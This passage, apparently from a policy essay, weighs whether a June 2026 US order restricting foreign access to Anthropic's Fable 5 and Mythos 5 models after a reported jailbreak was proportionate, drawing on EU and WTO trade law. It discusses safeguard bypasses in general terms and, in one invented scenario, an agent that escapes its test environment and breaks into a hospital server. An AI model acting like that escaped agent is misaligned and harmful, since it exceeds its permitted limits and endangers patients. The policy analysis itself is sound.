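The court upheld the hormone ban, saying that where lawmakers have wide discretion, it would strike down only a "manifestly inappropriate" measure. The test can therefore be lenient in practice. Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union requires EU institutions to respect proportionality, and this would bind the European Commission if it withdrew a model under the AI Act. American export control law has no general equivalent, so the test can show whether the June 2026 order was a good decision but not whether it was lawful.

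The principle behind Toh and Jain's three tiers, "proportionate accessibility", matches access to the danger of the model, whereas the European test of proportionality also counts the harm the restriction does. Toh and Jain do warn against tightly restricting low-risk systems out of worry about frontier ones.

### Disease-free areas

Trade law on food and animal health already has rules for regional restrictions after an incident. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, in force since 1995, covers measures such as a ban on beef from a country with an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Although the agreement doesn't apply to software, it deals with a similar problem, in which a government has to act before it knows how far a danger has spread.

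Article 5.7 of the WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures lets a country act provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The country must base the measure on the information it has, look for the information it lacks, and review the measure within a reasonable time. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Japan, which required separate pest-control tests for each variety of certain imported fruits but had not looked for evidence that the varieties differed in a way that mattered. Under a similar rule, a government that restricted a model because of one demonstration would have to start testing variations of the attack straight away.

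Article 6 requires countries to adapt their measures to conditions in different areas, including areas free of a disease. In 2014 Russia stopped importing pork from the whole European Union after African swine fever appeared in wild boar in Lithuania. The WTO's judges found that Russia had failed to adapt the ban to the regions without the disease. The exporting country must provide evidence that an area is free of disease and let the importer inspect it. An AI developer might similarly have to prove that it has fixed a safety problem.

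A jailbreak has no obvious equivalent of a disease-free area. Swine fever spreads from animal to animal, so a vet can test a herd in Spain and find it healthy. But every customer of a hosted model uses the same weights, so a prompt that works in Lithuania also works in Spain. The flaw is more like a design defect in a car, where recalling only the cars sold abroad would leave the rest defective.

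An area could still be low-risk because few people there would misuse the model, or because the police would catch those who did. The boundary in the first Heron example was based on this reasoning, as five partner countries had agreed to trace and prosecute misuse. But officials cannot test a population for the intention to attack water pumps the way they can test a pig for a virus.

A better counterpart is the "compartment" recognised by the World Organisation for Animal Health, a group of animals that farmers keep separate through shared hygiene and security practices instead of a border. A poultry company whose farms form a compartment can keep exporting during a bird flu outbreak in the surrounding province. An organisation using an AI model resembles a compartment if it has passed vetting, keeps records and controls who logs in. Under a similar rule, a Portuguese hospital's security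 team could prove that its own use was safe without vouching for everyone else in Portugal.

The trade rules also protect people in the country that adopts a measure from imported goods. The June order instead restricted what Americans could supply to foreigners, whose countries had not asked for the protection. An importing country that bans too much mostly raises prices for its own consumers and loses exporters' goodwill. A supplier country can leave most of the burden with foreigners, who can't vote its government out, which is a reason to examine its claims more strictly.

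### The argument for a regional restriction

The case for cutting off a region has five premises:

1. The incident shows a serious risk.
2. Most of that risk comes from people beyond the line.
3. The provider can enforce the line.
4. Nothing milder would do.
5. The harm prevented exceeds the cost.

The argument depends on all five premises being true. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three ($0.8^5\approx0.33$). The premises aren't fully independent, because evidence that a foreign group is already using a jailbreak would support both the first and the second.

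Developers dispute the claim of serious risk by pointing out that every model has jailbreaks. Anthropic argued in June that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially halt all new model deployments. A supporter of the restriction can reply that if testers get past a safeguard everyone thought was strong, people should be less confident that it will hold against other attempts. How much less confident depends on whether variations of the bypass reach anything dangerous, so this is a better reason to test those variations quickly than to assume the worst.

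The risk of misuse depends partly on what happens to the user, even though a prompt works as well in Chicago as in Moscow. Someone in Chicago who attacks a water company may go to prison, while a hacker working for a hostile intelligence service has that service's protection. This justifies restricting access for a few states that shelter hackers, but not for all foreigners, because a hacker in Manchester would also have to worry about the police.

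Enforcement is never perfect, and determined people evade a block more often than ordinary users do. Even limiting access to a short list of approved organisations can fail to keep others out. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that in April, unauthorised people reached the restricted Mythos model using information from a data breach. Supporters can answer that a block only has to make attacks more expensive, since an attacker with a stolen account may lose it at any time. That is plausible for criminals on a small budget, but less so for an intelligence service, which can afford many accounts.

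For hosted models, the weakest part of the case for a regional restriction is usually the claim that no milder measure would work, because the provider can change the safeguards for everyone. Changing them takes time. Anthropic needed about two weeks to review Amazon's finding and train a new classifier, and the bypass would have stayed open meanwhile. This delay justifies an interim measure, but the provider could disable just the affected function. A regional block becomes necessary if nobody can separate that function from the rest of the model, or if the provider refuses to disable it and the government has no power to order anything narrower.

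The last premise compares a nearly certain loss with an attack that might never have happened. Foreign customers, including defenders whom the next attack might hit, lose their tools on the first day. The best reply is that the two losses differ in kind, because a company can catch up after two weeks without a model, while a patient may die if an attack shuts down a hospital. This is a good argument for a short restriction, but it gets weaker every month as customers' losses add up and attackers find substitutes.

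### Measures from mild to severe

To apply the necessity step, officials need a list of alternatives. For a hosted model, these run roughly from mild to severe:

| Measure | Who loses what | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the safeguard | Some users have harmless requests blocked | The bypass is known and the provider can block it |
| Suspend accounts | Suspected users lose the model | The provider can identify the people misusing it |
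| Disable one function | Everyone loses one kind of help | The danger lies in a separable function, such as writing exploits |
| Limit to vetted users | The public loses the model or its dangerous functions | The provider can't block misuse but can check who a user is |
| Block a region | Everyone there loses the model | Most of the danger comes from a place where nobody can stop it |
| Withdraw worldwide | Everyone loses the model | The danger doesn't depend on who the user is, and nothing narrower works |

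Providers already disable some of a model's functions without withdrawing the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, Opus 5. The company concedes that this means Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and it plans to give trusted researchers more access. The measure greatly limits chemists designing medicines but doesn't affect teachers or accountants.

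The order is only approximate because severity depends on how much each person loses and how many people lose it. A clumsy patch that interrupts 200 million programmers once a week might do more total harm than blocking a country with 10,000 users. Limiting a public model to vetted users can cut off far more people than blocking one region. It also lets whoever does the vetting choose the customers. The Straits Times reported that when the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

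In an emergency, a government can start with a severe measure, without waiting for every milder one to fail, and relax it as it learns more. Article 5.7 allows this for animal disease. Permanent withdrawal might also be right for some models. Toh and Jain propose a "Capability Boundary", a level of capability above which nobody should deploy a system under any access arrangement.

### A rule for weighing harm and cost

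A simple rule for the balancing step is to restrict access only if

$$H\times e\times s>C.$$

$H$ is the harm that officials expect if they do nothing. $e$ is the share of $H$ that the restriction would prevent if attackers could not switch to a substitute, such as a downloaded model. $s$ is the share of that prevented harm for which attackers have no substitute. $C$ is the cost of the restriction to everyone, including foreigners. $H$ and $C$ must cover the same period and use the same unit, here millions of dollars.

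The share $e$ combines two of the premises. If 80 per cent of the expected harm comes from people beyond the line, and the block stops half of it, then $e=0.8\times0.5=0.4$. With an invented $H=100$ and $C=30$, the result depends on substitutes:

| Share with no substitute ($s$) | Harm prevented ($H\times e\times s$) | Cost ($C$) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 30 | Don't restrict |
| 0.75 | 30 | 30 | Break even |
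| 0.9 | 36 | 30 | Restrict |

A restriction that is proportionate in June can stop being proportionate by September. Suppose these figures are monthly, and that $s$ starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.05 a month as open-weight models improve. After three months $s$ reaches 0.75, and from then on the restriction does more harm than it prevents.

Passing the rule only means a block is better than doing nothing. To apply the necessity step, officials have to compare it with the milder measures. They also have to recalculate $H$ after a repair. If a patch removes 90 per cent of the expected harm, $H$ falls to 10, and the block prevents only 3.6 even with $s=0.9$, at a cost of 30.

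The rule is least reliable for rare catastrophes. A one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster has an expected harm of $100 million, the same as a certain loss of $100 million, but many people would pay more to avoid the disaster because a society may not recover from it. The estimate also depends heavily on the probability. A block with $e=0.4$ and $s=0.9$ prevents $3.6 million of expected harm if the true chance is one in 10,000, and $360 million if it is one in 100. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack that precisely, so officials can usually choose a probability that supports the decision they already prefer.

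A single total also doesn't show how the cost is distributed. A cost of $30 million could mean $3 each for 10 million people, or $1 million each for 30 hospitals, and the hospitals would have a much better claim to an exemption. The rule also leaves out the unfairness of refusing someone because of her passport, and the damage to trust if customers conclude that their supplier's government may cut them off again. An official could add these to $C$, but any figure would be mostly a guess.

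### Three invented incidents

Suppose Northgate, which makes Heron, has three different accidents. In each case, its government considers blocking hosted access in the fifty-four countries outside its group of partners, which would cost 30.

| Incident | $H$ | $e$ | $s$ | Harm prevented | Worth more than 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bypass in the hosted model | 100 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 36 | Yes |
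| Leaked weights | 500 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 4 | No |
| An escaped agent | 300 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | No |

In the first incident, researchers find a prompt that makes Heron write attack code, and Northgate needs ten days to train a new classifier. The regional block passes the rule with a net benefit of 6. Northgate could instead turn off all of Heron's hacking functions everywhere for those ten days. Suppose this would stop 90 per cent of the harm before allowing for substitutes, and cost 20, mostly in lost work for security teams. With the same substitutes as before, it would prevent 81 ($100\times0.9\times0.9$), for a net benefit of 61, so the regional block isn't necessary, although it is suitable and arguably balanced.

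In the second case, an employee posts Heron's weights online and thousands of people download them before anyone notices. The expected harm is five times greater, so the government will be under pressure to act dramatically. But almost every attacker can now use the leaked weights instead of the hosted version, so blocking the hosted version would mostly hurt customers who use it through Northgate with its safeguards on. The government would do better to warn the likely targets and ask cloud providers to look for people running the stolen model. The answer would be different if only one foreign laboratory had the weights and had not yet shared them, because other attackers would still lack a copy.

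In the third case, an agent that Northgate is testing gets out of its test environment and breaks into a hospital's server in country B. As in the Medicare breach, no customer took part, so cutting off customers prevents none of the harm. A regional restriction would make sense only if the fault were local. For example, an agent sold to the public might go wrong only when it connects to the payment system that B's banks use. Northgate could then switch off the agent's payments in B without restricting it elsewhere. The other countries would be the closest software equivalent of a disease-free area, because they don't have the system that causes the failure.

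### The administration's case for the June order

David Sacks, the White House adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order the day after Anthropic shut off the models. He mainly argued that a failure of Fable's guardrails would expose Mythos' hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware reported that he thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon would almost certainly be serious. He also wrote that Anthropic had to patch any vulnerability, "big or small", according to the copy of his post in *anthropic 13 june 2026* (2026).

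Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency for lobbying for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon and then dismissing a hole in the protection around it. The accusation makes it hard for Anthropic to argue that a complete failure of Fable's safeguards would have been minor, though it doesn't show that the hole was dangerous.

At least five other companies also called senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). What those companies said isn't public, so they may have been passing on the same finding. A well-known jailbreaker had also claimed on X on 10 June to have got past Fable's safety controls, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. The Next Web treated that claim as the basis for the order, but Anthropic later attributed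 the order to Amazon's report.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. In the best version of the administration's case, officials had a credible warning about the world's strongest hacking model, the company wouldn't withdraw it, and they couldn't know over a weekend how far the bypass went. An export control letter was the only legal tool that worked within hours, and officials lifted the restriction after eighteen days, once Anthropic had a new classifier.

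Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. A bad motive would be a reason to doubt the government's account of the evidence, but it wouldn't by itself make the restriction disproportionate, because proportionality depends on what the measure did and what alternatives were available.

### The security executives' open letter

The main public case against the order came on 14 June in an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", from a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the signatories asked Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to lift the controls on both models. Early signatories included Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos, and the computer scientist Paul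 Vixie, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

The letter said the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Like Anthropic, it argued that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi, could do what had alarmed the government. Stamos told Axios that the ability was writing a "proof of concept", which shows that attackers can exploit a flaw. Attackers can build on a proof of concept, but defenders also need one to understand what to protect.

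Stamos said Fable couldn't find all the security bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that Amazon hadn't claimed it could. In his view, only Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. He also said the Chinese were using and stockpiling vulnerabilities, so defenders were in a race to fix them.

The letter's two main claims seem to conflict, because defenders lost little in June if Kimi is as good as Fable, and attackers lost something too if Fable is much better. The signatories can mostly resolve this by distinguishing between tasks. Kimi could match the results in Amazon's report, while Fable might still be better at the long coding jobs that its safeguards allowed. Mythos was better still, and the order took it away from defenders who had already passed vetting.

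Some opponents of the order went too far. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders must assume adversaries already have frontier models or earlier ones almost as powerful. That assumption is sensible for planning a company's defences, but basing policy on it means setting $s$ close to zero without evidence. This would rule out every restriction on access, including Anthropic's own limits on Mythos.

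The signatories know the work well, but many of them depend on these tools for it, which gives them a reason to notice the harms of a ban before its benefits. Their detailed claims about Amazon's finding are consistent with Anthropic's tests and Katie Moussouris' reading of the report. The claim that there was no real risk is harder to support, because they couldn't know what a better version of the bypass would have produced.

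### Whether the June order was proportionate

The two sides were mostly talking about different things. The letter was about what Amazon's researchers had obtained, while Sacks was worried about what someone might obtain if Fable's safeguards failed completely. Attackers had good substitutes only for what the researchers had obtained. Judged only on Amazon's results, the order plainly fails the cost rule, so the administration has to justify it by the possibility of a much worse bypass.

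Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 200 million of them each lost $1 worth of use over the eighteen days, for a total of $200 million. Suppose also that attackers with a full bypass would have caused $20 billion of damage, all of which the shutdown would have prevented. The shutdown was then worth the cost if the chance of such an attack in those eighteen days was above 1 per cent. If attackers could have done 90 per cent of the damage with other models, that threshold would rise to 10 per cent.

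Reasonable people could disagree about whether the chance was above 1 per cent. Anthropic and its outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, but Britain's AI Security Institute had jailbroken Fable for longer tasks within days. The balancing step therefore doesn't settle whether the shutdown was proportionate. The shutdown easily passes the suitability step, because it certainly closed the bypass.

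The order fails on necessity. Fable already passed many cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could probably have sent all such requests there for two weeks while it trained the new classifier. That would have stopped the public from using any version of the bypass that relied on recognisable cyber requests, while other users kept access to the model. It might have missed a jailbreak that disguised its purpose, so it wasn't a perfect substitute for a shutdown. But the government asked for a fix or a withdrawal, and no public account mentions this option.

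Including Mythos 5 is even harder to defend. Its approved partners already had a version with fewer safeguards, so Amazon's bypass gave them little new. Semafor's report about a China-linked group would be a better reason, since its source said the White House feared someone would reverse-engineer the model or train a rival on its answers. But Anthropic knew who its partners were and could have suspended the ones under suspicion.

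Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the models weakens its position. If it had switched off Fable's cyber help on the Friday afternoon while it studied the report, the government would have had almost no case for an order. But the refusal shows only that officials had to compel the company to do something. The partial release of 26 June shows that Commerce could write a narrower requirement once it chose to.

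The order is easiest to defend as a provisional measure for the first few days. Under the standard of Article 5.7, officials had some pertinent information, and they later gathered more and reviewed the restriction. By Monday 15 June, when Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials, both sides could examine the technique together. From then on, the government needed to justify keeping Fable offline everywhere, and it never published a justification.

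Secret evidence could change this verdict. If officials knew that a foreign intelligence service was already using a full bypass of Fable's safeguards through hundreds of ordinary accounts in many countries, suspending accounts would have been too slow, and blocking a list of hostile countries would have missed most of the accounts. Shutting Fable down until the new classifier was ready would then have been proportionate, but the evidence would have supported withdrawing it from Americans as well as foreigners.
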